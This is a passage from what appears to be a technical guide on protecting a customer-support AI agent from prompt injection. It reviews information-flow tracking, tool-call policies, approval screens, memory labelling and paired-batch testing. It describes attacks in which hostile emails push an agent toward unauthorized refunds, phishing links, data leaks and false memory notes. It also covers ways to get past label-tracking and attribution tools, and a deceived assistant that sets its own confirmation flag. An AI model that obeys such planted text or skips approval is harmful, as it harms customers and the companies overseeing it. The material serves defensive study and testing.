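The researchers also knew which fields the attacks would use. They labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, to get a clear baseline. The developer of a real agent doesn't know this in advance and may label a field trusted by mistake.

Finally, their payment policy checks the label of the call but ignores the labels of its inputs, so it would allow a payment to an account number from an untrusted email if the planner chose to pay before reading anything untrusted. CaMeL's policies can prevent this substitution. A support company should use the stricter version, which also requires the destination to be trusted.

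#### Completed tasks

The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack. In the middle row for each model, an ordinary agent keeps everything in one context, and the software enforces the policies on the joined label, as it would for a mixed batch.

| Model | Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
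| GPT-4o | One context, policies on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES, policies on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1 | No protection | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1 | One context, policies on | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1 | FIDES, policies on | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

On average, hiding values in variables recovered 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a model that reasons before answering. The protected agent still trailed the unprotected one by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. A developer deciding whether to add the protection will care more about that gap than about the gains, which Costa and colleagues emphasise. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or reading untrusted data it didn't need. Both models are old, and newer ones should make fewer such mistakes.

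Better models can't recover all of it. In 43% to 44% of the banking and Slack tasks, the agent has to read untrusted data to know what to do next. Once it does, the policies are meant to block many actions. Constrained queries might help with some of these tasks, but Costa and colleagues left them out of the tests because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. The yes-or-no endorsement behind the refund for order 1182 is part of FIDES's design, but the tests didn't measure how well it works.

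### Estimating which messages mattered

Giving every output the worst label in the context is safe but often wrong. A reply to Ana may not depend on the hostile email at all, even though the model read both messages. Several research groups have tried to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the others, an approach known as permissive propagation.

Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Siddiqui and others. The method looks for a subset of the messages that accounts for the model's answer, then has the model answer again with only that subset in the context. The second answer is about as useful as the first and may carry a better label. The model can't copy from the omitted messages because it doesn't see them the second time, but they can still affect which messages the method keeps, which is an implicit flow.

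#### Sightline

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates each input's influence on a model's answer from the model's attention heads. The tool runs the model once over a recorded prompt and answer and measures how strongly each head attends to each input while producing the answer. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, turns these measurements into a score for each input. Sightline drops the label of any input that scores below a threshold.

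The researchers used other labelled calls to set the threshold so that, on average, Sightline wrongly drops about 1% of the inputs that did affect the answer. Sightline met that target with four open models on calls from 2,103 groups of open-source projects that weren't in its training data. It removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, compared with 22.4% to 37.7% for the best competing method, and takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. When Xu and colleagues used Sightline to track labels in an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary ones, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

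Only 12% to 14% of the inputs in these programs had no effect on the answer, so removing about half of those inputs' labels removes well under a tenth of all labels. A batch agent might gain more, because most of the 20 items are irrelevant to any one reply.

Xu and colleagues also prove that such a measurement can't guarantee that an input had no effect. They construct an attention head that gives an input a weight of about two billionths, yet changing that input reverses the model's answer. Noninterference depends on what would have happened if the message had been different, and the measurement covers only the run that happened. None of the inputs that mattered in their data received so little attention, but nobody had written those inputs to deceive Sightline.

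The 1% figure also depends on new calls resembling those used to set the threshold. An attacker can search for text that Sightline misjudges. Even without searching, an attacker who influences one output in each of the support agent's 144 daily runs could expect one or two of those outputs a day to lose the "untrusted" label. Sightline also misses more when the model is most certain of its answer, as the model could easily be in a yes-or-no decision about a refund. In a separate analysis with the threshold set to miss 5% of the inputs that mattered, Sightline missed 10.1% of them in the most confident fifth of answers.

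#### NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run. For each consequential action, it first checks the action's inputs for content from untrusted sources, by searching for a planted marker, overlapping text and similar meaning. If it finds none, it gives another model the history and a copy with one source replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have taken the action. This can detect some implicit flows. NeuroTaint also saves labels with stored notes, so it can trace a source into later sessions.

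The researchers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, to test NeuroTaint. In half of the scenarios, an untrusted source affects an action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. It caught all 60 flows that left a planted marker or overlapping text, 75 of 85 that it had to recognise by meaning, and 37 of 40 in which the source affected the action only by influencing a decision.

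For comparison, Cai and colleagues used FIDES's labels and tool paths to detect flows, and report that it found 108 of the real flows and raised 106 false alarms. These counts are little evidence of how well FIDES protects an agent, because it is designed to hide untrusted values and refuse forbidden calls while the agent is running.

NeuroTaint could help the support company find out which email caused a refund, but it can't block a refund that has already gone out. In a batch, its second model reads the hostile text, which could mislead it. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time, so if two hostile emails make the same false claim, replacing either one won't stop the action, and NeuroTaint may identify neither as the cause. An attacker can create this situation by sending the same email twice. Xu and colleagues prove that removing one copy at a time can't reveal influence when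 another copy has the same effect.

### Proving that the tracking works

Exact tracking can also go wrong if the software that carries the labels has gaps. Garby and colleagues found several by studying CaMeL's interpreter. One works like this program, in which the balance is secret:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("attacker", "rich")
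```

If the balance is high, the first condition makes `tmp` false and CaMeL labels it secret. The second condition then fails, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. If the balance is low, `tmp` stays true and public, and `rich` becomes false. Either way, `rich` is public and reveals whether the balance is high. The leak occurs because CaMeL relabels a variable only when the program changes it, and a line that is skipped can also reveal the secret.

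Another gap lies outside the interpreter, in the ordinary Python code that lets the planner try again when a program fails. This code doesn't track labels, so each failure can reveal one bit, whether a policy blocked the attempt, and repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret. A third gap affects integrity, because inserting an untrusted value into text makes the value count as trusted.

An attacker who can write only emails can't put the program above into CaMeL's plan. But a plan written without malicious intent could contain the same pattern by accident, and the policies would then be checking an incorrect label.

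#### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues propose an alternative, the LLMbda calculus, which is a small programming language for agents. Every value carries a label. Each conversation with a model also carries a label, which is the join of the labels of all the messages added to it. If a secret decides which branch a program takes, and the program tries to add a message to a public conversation inside that branch, the interpreter stops the run.

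Stopping can itself reveal something, so the theorem they prove is slightly weaker than full noninterference. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer may not see. If both always finish, the observer sees each possible result with the same probability in either run. If they sometimes don't finish, the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most the average chance of not finishing:

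Δ ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2.

Here Δ is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome or group of outcomes, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the chances that the first and second runs fail to finish. If *d*₁ is 2% and *d*₂ is 4%, Δ is at most 3 percentage points.

The proof covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run, and it applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model. Garby and colleagues checked it with the proof software Lean. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but the guarantee depends on the developer labelling every source correctly and putting checks in every sensitive tool. An attacker who can tell whether a run stopped could also learn up to one bit from it. The support agent starts 144 times a day, so this leak could reach 144 bits a day.

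Endorsement is an explicit command in the language, so a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't reveal secrets.

#### The disagreement with FIDES

Garby and colleagues criticise FIDES for two deliberate relaxations. It doesn't track secrets that leak through the agent's choice of tools, and it lets policies accept untrusted values that can take only a few settings. They argue that when such a value gets through, nobody can tell from the run whether it was an intended exception or a leak.

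Costa and colleagues had already defended the first choice, arguing that full noninterference would in practice forbid the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had read a secret. They settled for explicit secrecy, which stops secrets from being copied but not from influencing which tools the agent calls. They noted that web browsers and a tracker for Android phones make the same compromise. CaMeL's developers also acknowledged the problem of repeated attempts, and censored error messages to reduce it.

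The LLMbda calculus also needs exceptions. Garby and colleagues used it to build Randori, an agent that tests its program on made-up data so that errors caused by real emails can't influence the next attempt. With GPT-5.2 and label tracking on, Randori completed 75.0% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Some of that advantage comes from endorsement. Without it, the completion rate fell from 75.0% to 62.5% on Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% on MiMo-v2.5.

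Both successful attacks on Randori were on the task with the replaced payment file, and they worked because the agent had endorsed the file's contents. Without endorsement, the software blocked the attack. Randori's planner model writes the endorsements before reading any untrusted data, but Garby and colleagues concede that nothing stops it from endorsing too much. A person should write the endorsements for the support agent.

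### Writing the policies

Someone at the company has to decide who should be able to cause a refund, because none of these systems can determine that. The developer then has to turn the decision into labels and checks. Costa and colleagues wrote three general policies and assigned one to each of 27 tools. The support agent has fewer tools but needs more specific rules.

| Action | Who may influence it | Who may receive the information |
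|---|---|---|
| Reply to a customer | That customer and the company | That customer |
| Attach a label to an email | The email's sender and the company | Company staff |
| Refund an order | The owner names the order, the order system sets the amount and card, and the customer supplies a yes or no | The customer who paid |
| Send the daily summary | Anyone | The owner |

The daily summary needs no trusted inputs because the owner reads it knowing that strangers contributed.

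Labels have to be as detailed as the policies that use them. If one label covers a whole order record, a delivery note typed by the customer makes the amount untrusted too, and the software refuses every refund. If the developer instead marks the whole record as trusted, an attacker's text in the note could reach the planner. FIDES can label each field separately.

A policy that is too strict stops legitimate work. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, another system that enforces information-flow rules, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its developers observe that many of the tasks need flows that no secure policy would allow. The danger is that someone responds by switching the policies off or endorsing whole emails. Before loosening a rule, the developer should check which label caused the refusal. If the software refused a reply because the model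 had read another customer's email, splitting the call solves the problem without an exception to the rule.

A policy that is too loose is harder to notice, because everything appears to work. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection classifier passes it, but warn that this would dilute the guarantees. The hostile email would then only need to get past the classifier, and every later check would treat its contents as the company's own.

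## Checking actions, approvals and memory

Policies state in general terms who may influence a refund. When the support agent proposes a specific refund, software must still check whether anything in the batch justifies it. The agent's login can't settle this, because it works for every order on every run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether a person has delegated the authority for each tool call, and whether the content that prompted the call is entitled to use that authority. In a batch, software must make the second check for each item, because 20 items with different rights share one login.

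### Tying each action to an item

*PIPES* (2026), a defence that checks whether tool results stay within their sources' roles, attributes text to the most specific source available rather than to the inbox or web page that contains it. An email therefore gets no extra trust from arriving beside one from the owner. *ToolFence* uses a less precise software record, which shows only whether each input came from the user, a named tool or the agent's own model. A model then uses this record to judge each call. If one tool fetched all 14 emails, the record would show the same source for the attacker's email as for the customer's.

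For the refund of order 1182, the agent could submit the order number with two item identifiers, one for the message that authorizes the refund and one for the email that asks for it. Software outside the model's control would then check that:

1. both items belong to this run;
2. the authorizing message came from the owner's signed-in account and names order 1182;
3. the email passed DMARC and its sender's address belongs to that order;
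4. a separate model call, which reads only that email, agrees that it asks for a refund;
5. nobody has refunded the order already.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) calls the mistake these checks prevent "correct tool, wrong parameter source". In its design, a planner receives only the user's request and the list of tools, then specifies which tools may supply each critical input.

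The model may name the wrong item, either by mistake or because the hostile email has deceived it.

| What the model submits | What the software does |
|---|---|
| The hostile email as the authorization | Refuses, because it didn't come from the owner's account |
| The owner's message as authorization for order 1190 | Refuses, because the message doesn't name that order |
| The hostile email as the customer's request | Refuses, because the address doesn't belong to the order |
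| The customer's question about a late parcel as the request | Refuses, if the separate call reads the email correctly |
| Ana's email as the reason for a reply containing a phishing link | Allows it, because the agent may reply to Ana |

As the last row shows, the hostile email can cause a reply that the model attributes to Ana's email, because an identifier is only the model's claim about why it acted. The check restricts which actions can happen, but keeping the link out of Ana's reply requires a separate context or a check on the text. The software should also limit retries, because a deceived model could otherwise name each email in the batch until one passed the check.

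*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes information that completes an authorization the user has already given from information that expands it. The customer's request meets a condition the owner set, but an email demanding a refund for order 1190 would expand the owner's instruction. *AgentCap* (2026) grants authority for one task instead of a whole session. The owner's message would permit one refund, and that permission should lapse after use.

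A simpler rule needs no identifiers. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a mail tool that records where each address appeared. The assistant can write to an address from a message's header, but the tool refuses any address that has appeared only in body text or an attachment. This stops an instruction to forward invoices to an unfamiliar address, however persuasive the wording. But the rule still lets the assistant send mail to the attacker's own address, which is in the "From" line, and to any other address the attacker adds under "Cc". A per-item rule would also limit what the assistant may send to those addresses.

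### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub's Agentic Workflows separate proposing a change from making it. The agent has read-only access. To post a comment, it calls a tool that merely adds an entry to a file. After the agent stops, a separate job with write access reads the file. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires that job to work in this order:

1. Reject entries that don't fit the format for their type.
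2. Count the entries of each type against a limit, which by default is one comment and one new issue per run.
3. Clean the text, for instance by removing invisible characters and disarming commands.
4. Replace links to domains outside the developer's list, if there is one.
5. Check that the developer has allowed the target repository.
6. Resolve references to other items, then make the change.

The link filter would remove the phishing link from a public reply, but it is off until the developer supplies a list. A preview mode shows proposed changes without making them, which is useful for trying out a new agent.

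When the agent exceeds a limit, the job rejects every entry of that type, not just the excess. This avoids half-finished work, but in a batch it lets an attacker block the agent's replies to other people. If the limit is three comments and the agent has answered three people, a hostile comment that prompts a fourth answer causes the job to reject all four.

GitHub also has a simple form of per-item authority. By default, the agent can comment only on the issue, proposed code change or discussion that started the run, and the software ignores any other item number the agent supplies. A nightly run over many issues has no such starting item, so for the agent to answer each issue, the developer has to set the target to `*`, which lets the agent choose where to comment. The workflow therefore loses this protection when it batches issues instead of starting a run for each event.

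GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still write plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. The GitLost leak, for example, required only one comment. The October specification addresses that case separately by requiring restrictions on public destinations when a workflow handles private data, unless the developer opts out.

### Progent's rules on tool inputs

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check each tool call at the moment the agent makes it. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its inputs. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule for the owner's request could be:

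```
allow refund when { order == 1182 }
```

A model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and can propose changes as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed, and the list includes posting a summary to Slack. To finish, the agent needs a permission that the initial policy didn't include. An attacker could use an email to request new permissions in the same way.

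Progent handles this by comparing the old and new policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that decides logical formulas exactly, tests this condition. Progent immediately applies changes that narrow permissions. It treats any other change as an expansion and requires approval. If a hostile email tricks the model that writes the policies into adding a permission, the solver still detects the addition.

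With GPT-4o, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as without Progent. In these tests, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent read any email. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

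Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as persuading an agent to prefer the attacker's product, or attacks that change only the text of an answer. That explains why it let through more than a fifth of the forged-data attacks by Choi and colleagues.

Batches make the first gap wider. Let *P*ᵢ be the policy that item *i* would justify by itself. A run that handles all 20 items needs a policy that allows

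*A*(*P*₁) ∪ *A*(*P*₂) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*P*₂₀),

and any item may then trigger any call in that set. The agent has to be able to write to all 14 customers, so the hostile email can use permissions that exist only because of the other 13. A separate run and policy for each customer would avoid this.

### Writing the rules

| | Safe outputs | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Types of change, their number, links and targets | Any input of any tool |
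| Who writes them | The developer, once per workflow | A model for each task, plus any permanent rules people add |
| When the check happens | After the agent has stopped | Before each call |
| What gets through | Harmful text in a permitted comment | Harmful text, and bad choices within the task's permissions |

Safe outputs are easier to set up, since a developer can configure a triage bot in a few lines, but they cover only changes on GitHub. Progent works with any tool and can limit a refund to one order, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing them by hand is error-prone.

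Ordinary users may be poor at writing permission policies in advance. In an early sample of 94 people from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), those who did so blocked 25 percentage points less of an agent's overreach than those who approved actions case by case. Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A support company should still have its developer write and test the permanent rules, and have the owner supply only the order number.

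Checking a batch's proposed changes after the agent has stopped lets software compare them all before any takes effect. It could flag, for example, that 13 replies to different customers contain the same new link. Progent could miss this because it examines one call at a time, and each reply looks ordinary by itself.

### When human approval helps

Progent's perfect score depended on a person reviewing some of its policy updates. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but at that rate, if the support agent proposed five updates per run, a person would still get about 43 approval requests a day.

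People quickly stop reading approval requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

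Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default, and paid testers have less to lose than people working on their own code. Still, the decline over a session suggests that making many requests does harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

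Approval works better for a few important decisions. Anthropic still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. Its users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read plans more closely than single commands. The support company's owner could approve a standing plan once and then see only unusual refunds.

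#### What the approval screen should show

A person can't correct the agent's mistake if the request for approval repeats it, as happened when Choi and colleagues forged a maintainer's comment. Considus' mail tool has a related weakness, which its maker admits. The tool sends mail only when the assistant sets a "confirmed" flag, but a deceived assistant could set the flag without asking anyone.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what reviewers need to see. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices, but a hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

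They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged six harmless and six harmful requests.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
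| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The extra facts account for most of the improvement. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Half of all requests were harmful, which probably kept people more alert than months of harmless requests would. Even so, they approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests on the best screen. Reviewing the support agent's roughly 2,000 email replies a day at 33 seconds each would take one person more than 18 hours.

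For a refund, software should build the screen from its own records and leave out the agent's explanation.

| What the screen shows | What mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The owner's message, word for word | The agent has gone beyond the request |
| The customer's whole email, with any hidden text made visible | The customer asked about a parcel, not a refund |
| The sender's verified address and the orders linked to it | Somebody else sent the email |
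| The exact amount, card and order, and whether anyone can reverse the payment | The money is going to the wrong place |

The approval should apply only to the tool call shown on the screen. If the payment amount or the card changes afterwards, the software has to ask for approval again.

### The HEARTBEAT study

A false note in the agent's memory can affect every later run, whereas a refused refund does no further harm. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how such notes arise in the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Its background check, called the heartbeat, shared a session with the user's conversation, so text from a feed could enter the agent's context without appearing in the chat window. If the user later asked the agent to save what it had learned, the agent might write a claim from the feed into its memory file without recording the source. In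 a new session, the agent would load the file and treat the claim as its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering".

The experiments used a private copy of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, with nine false claims planted in it. Three claims recommended software versions with known security flaws, three favoured the riskier of two invented financial services, and three cited academic papers that don't exist. None of the posts needed to give the agents an instruction. Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts. The same model judged whether the agents' later answers relied on the false claims.

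The first experiment tested the agents right after they read the post, in the same session. When a moderator posted the claim and every comment agreed with it, the claim misled the "bold" agent in 61.1% of cases and the "skeptical" one in 16.7%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and an attacker can produce that agreement by opening several accounts.

The other two experiments tested whether the claim carried over to a new session. In one, the agent read only the false post. In the other, the post was one of 20 in a forum that kept growing. The table shows how often the agent saved the claim and how often the claim misled it later, without web search.

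| What the user asked the agent to save | Single post: saved | Single post: misled | One in 20: saved | One in 20: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Anything interesting", as a casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| What it had learned that day | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Useful findings from a review of the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

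When the agents could search the web, the highest rates of misled answers fell from 75.6% to 42.2% and from 17.8% to 11.1%. The agents didn't always search, and sometimes relied on the forum anyway.

The zeros in the top row show that the agents made these mistakes in a new session only if they had saved something. The other figures are rough. If each of the five agents was tested once on each of the nine claims, there were 45 runs, and 17.8% is eight of them. The study also covers only one small model and an old version of OpenClaw. A fix proposed in February removes uneventful heartbeat turns from the session's record but keeps the shared session. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording sources and isolating the heartbeat, but they tested neither.

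### Memory that keeps its labels

The support agent could make the same mistake if it saved a note that customers who quote code K7 have an approved refund. The hostile email behind the note shares a context with at most 19 other items. If the note lasts 30 days and the agent reads it on every run, the note will be in the context for 86,400 items. Giving each email its own model call doesn't prevent this if every call also loads the same notes.

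The software should therefore store each note with the identifiers of the items it came from, their senders and the date. The model shouldn't write this record, because it may drop the source when it rewords the text. If the model combines two notes, the combined note should keep the labels of both. The software should never treat a note as authorization. The refund check requires a message from the owner's account, so the K7 note can't satisfy it.

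Agents also need to keep untrusted notes apart from trusted ones. GitHub does this by storing an agent's memory in four branches, one for each level of trust. A run can read notes from its own level and higher ones, but can write only to its own. Notes from a run that read strangers' text therefore never reach a run restricted to approved content. However, the specification requires the software to import older, unlabelled memory at the highest level, so a note that a stranger influenced before the upgrade becomes fully trusted. Starting with an empty memory would be safer.

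These levels still don't separate the attacker from the other customers, so the software can keep separate notes for each customer and load them only alongside that customer's emails. The K7 note would then affect only its author.

Untrusted notes should also expire, because nobody will notice every attack. A limit of seven days would reduce the K7 note's reach from 86,400 items to 20,160. Saving a note again must not delay its expiry, or the agent could keep a false claim indefinitely by rereading and rewriting it.

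### Undoing a bad batch

GitHub saves the memory after every run under that run's number, even if the agent failed. A developer can therefore go back to the version before an attack, but would lose any honest notes written since. A more selective repair needs a log of what each model call read and wrote, including notes, and of every action it led to. GitHub's *Under the hood* recommends logging at each boundary between components so that developers can reconstruct what happened. For the support agent, the repair would go like this:

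1. Pause the agent and set the hostile email aside.
2. Find every model call that read the email, and list the notes and actions that came from those calls.
3. Find later calls that read any of those notes, and add their notes and actions to the list.
4. Repeat the previous step until the list stops growing.
5. Delete the listed notes, reverse what the company can reverse, and process the honest items again from the originals.

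If the agent read all 20 items in one context, the list will include everything it did on that run. If it read them in separate calls, the list may contain only one reply and one note.

The company can't recall an email, and may not be able to recover a refund. The software can hold both for half an hour, with little inconvenience to the customer, and cancel them if a later check finds a problem. If replies have already gone out, the company can use the log to find which customers to warn.

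## Testing whether messages affect one another

Before the support agent goes live, the developer should test whether one message can change how it handles the others. The direct way is to run the same batch with and without a hostile message and compare how the agent handles the rest. Yue and Yao made this kind of comparison for maths and reading questions. A test for an agent also has to cover tool calls and allow for variation in the model's answers from run to run.

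### The paired-batch test

Suppose the developer has collected 100 realistic batches, each with 19 honest items and one empty place. The test also needs a copy of the order system, a mailbox that delivers nothing, and a saved starting state, including the agent's memory, to restore before every run. For each batch, the developer would:

1. Put a harmless email in the empty place and run the agent.
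2. Run exactly the same batch again.
3. Swap in a different harmless email of similar length and run the agent.
4. Swap in a hostile email of similar length and run the agent.
5. Compare what the agent did with each of the other 19 items, including labels, tool calls and their inputs, replies and notes saved to memory.

Leaving the place empty would be a weaker control because it shortens the batch and moves later items up. Xie and Alanwar found that changes in an item's surroundings alter decisions even without an attack. The table uses invented results to show why the test needs both harmless emails.

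| Runs compared | Other items handled differently | What causes the differences |
|---|---|---|
| The same batch twice | 4% | Random variation |
| Two different harmless emails | 9% | Random variation and the ordinary effect of a neighbour |
| A harmless email and the hostile one | 15% | Both of these and the attack |

Let *D*(*x*, *y*) be the share of other items that the agent handles differently when email *x* fills the empty place instead of email *y*. With *h* for the hostile email and *n* and *n*′ for the harmless ones, the interference due to the attack is

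*D*(*h*, *n*) − *D*(*n*, *n*′).

Here the difference is 15 − 9 = 6 percentage points. Without the harmless runs, a developer would have attributed all 15 points to the attack.

The average can hide an attack on a single target. An email that always gets one particular alert mislabelled changes only one item in 19, or 5.3%, so the developer should also record how often the agent mishandled the attacker's target. To catch false notes like the one about code K7, the developer can run another honest batch after the hostile one without restoring the memory.

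### What to vary

Testing one hostile email in one position reveals little about other emails and positions. The developer could test three positions in the batch (first, middle and last), three batch sizes (5, 10 and 20) and four sources of hostile text (a stranger, an existing customer, an issue commenter and text copied into an alert). Six attack aims would cover the main harms: adding a link to every reply, revealing another customer's details, mislabelling an alarm, distorting a ranking, producing a false count and issuing an unauthorized refund. Some attacks should give instructions and others should forge records, because Choi and colleagues found that defences can stop nearly all attacks of one kind and miss half of the other.

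That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 6 = 216 combinations. Each gets one attack run and three harmless runs, for a total of 864 runs. If each run took one call, the input would cost less than $40 at Claude Opus 5.5's price. One attack run is too few to judge a single combination, but each position appears in 72 combinations and each source in 54, which is enough to reveal large differences.

The test should also log whether the hostile item entered the context. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Probe*, point out that tests of phone agents usually plant an attack on one fixed screen and record an agent as safe if it never opens that screen. Their system watches which screens the agent visits, plants the attack on one of them and refines the wording, and it succeeded more often than attacks written by people. In a batch, the agent may never read the hostile email because a spam filter removes it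 or a full queue drops it. The developer should report the success rate both for all attempts and for those that entered the context, because the overall rate depends on a filter that another attacker might get past.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Interference per item | The share of other items that change with the hostile email, minus the share that change between two harmless ones |
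| Harmful actions per batch | Wrong refunds, replies with the attacker's content, hidden alarms and false notes, divided by the number of attacked batches |
| Leaked content | The share of attacked batches in which one customer's information reaches somebody not entitled to it |
| Benign utility | As in AgentDojo, on batches with no hostile item |
| Comparison accuracy | How well the agent ranks, counts and matches items with no hostile item |

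Many differences between runs are harmless changes of wording, so harmful actions should be counted separately. Suppose 14 pairs of runs differ in whether a harmful action occurred. In 12 pairs it occurred only with the hostile email, and in the other two only with the harmless one. If the hostile email had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

To detect leaks, the developer can put a different made-up reference number in each item, then search every outgoing message, web address and tool input for numbers that don't belong there. This search misses information the agent has reworded, so a person should also read a sample of the replies. A model can help judge free text, but code should check concrete effects such as payments, as it does in AgentDojo.

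Isolating messages may make the agent less accurate at comparing them, so comparison accuracy should be tested. The developer could have people rank 14 emails by urgency, which gives 91 pairs, and count how many pairs the agent puts in the same order, with a tie counting as half. The test batches should also include duplicate bug reports and comments that make sense only when read with an earlier comment. Running these tasks once in a shared context and once with separate calls shows how much isolation reduces accuracy.

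These measures are needed even when a defence rarely interrupts the agent. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence on 123 ordinary tasks, and it sent eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. Those figures show that the defence seldom interrupted the agent, but not how many tasks the agent completed correctly. *Gandalf the Red*, a study of attacks on applications built on language models, argues more broadly that tests of defences often ignore how much the defences hinder legitimate users.

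### How many trials are enough

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still have a success rate above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which a clean result in *n* independent trials would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
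| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Finding no successful attacks in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a success rate of nearly 1% per attacked batch. At that rate, an attacker who gets an email into all 144 of the support agent's daily batches could expect 1.4 successes a day, or ten a week. If the batches are independent, the chance of at least one success in a day is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or 76%. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker would succeed less than once a year on average, the developer would need about 157,000 trials without a success.

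The trials must also be independent, and repeats of the same text may not be. Suppose the developer writes ten hostile emails and runs each of them 30 times. If each email either always works or never does, the 300 runs count as only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%. Adding 30 new emails would improve the test more than running the old ones 300 more times. Similarly, 19 unaffected items in one batch do not count as 19 trials, because a single failure of the attack may explain them all.

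Designs that give each item its own context allow a stronger check that needs no statistics. The software can save the exact text it sends to the model for each honest item and compare that text between the hostile and harmless batches. If the two versions are identical, the hostile email can't have influenced that call. Any difference points to something the calls share, such as a memory note or a running summary. The developer can run this check automatically after every software change and use statistical tests only for the steps that combine items.

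### Attackers who adapt

The upper limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. A real attacker whose first email fails will write another, and may look for whatever the defence misses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt in this way. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

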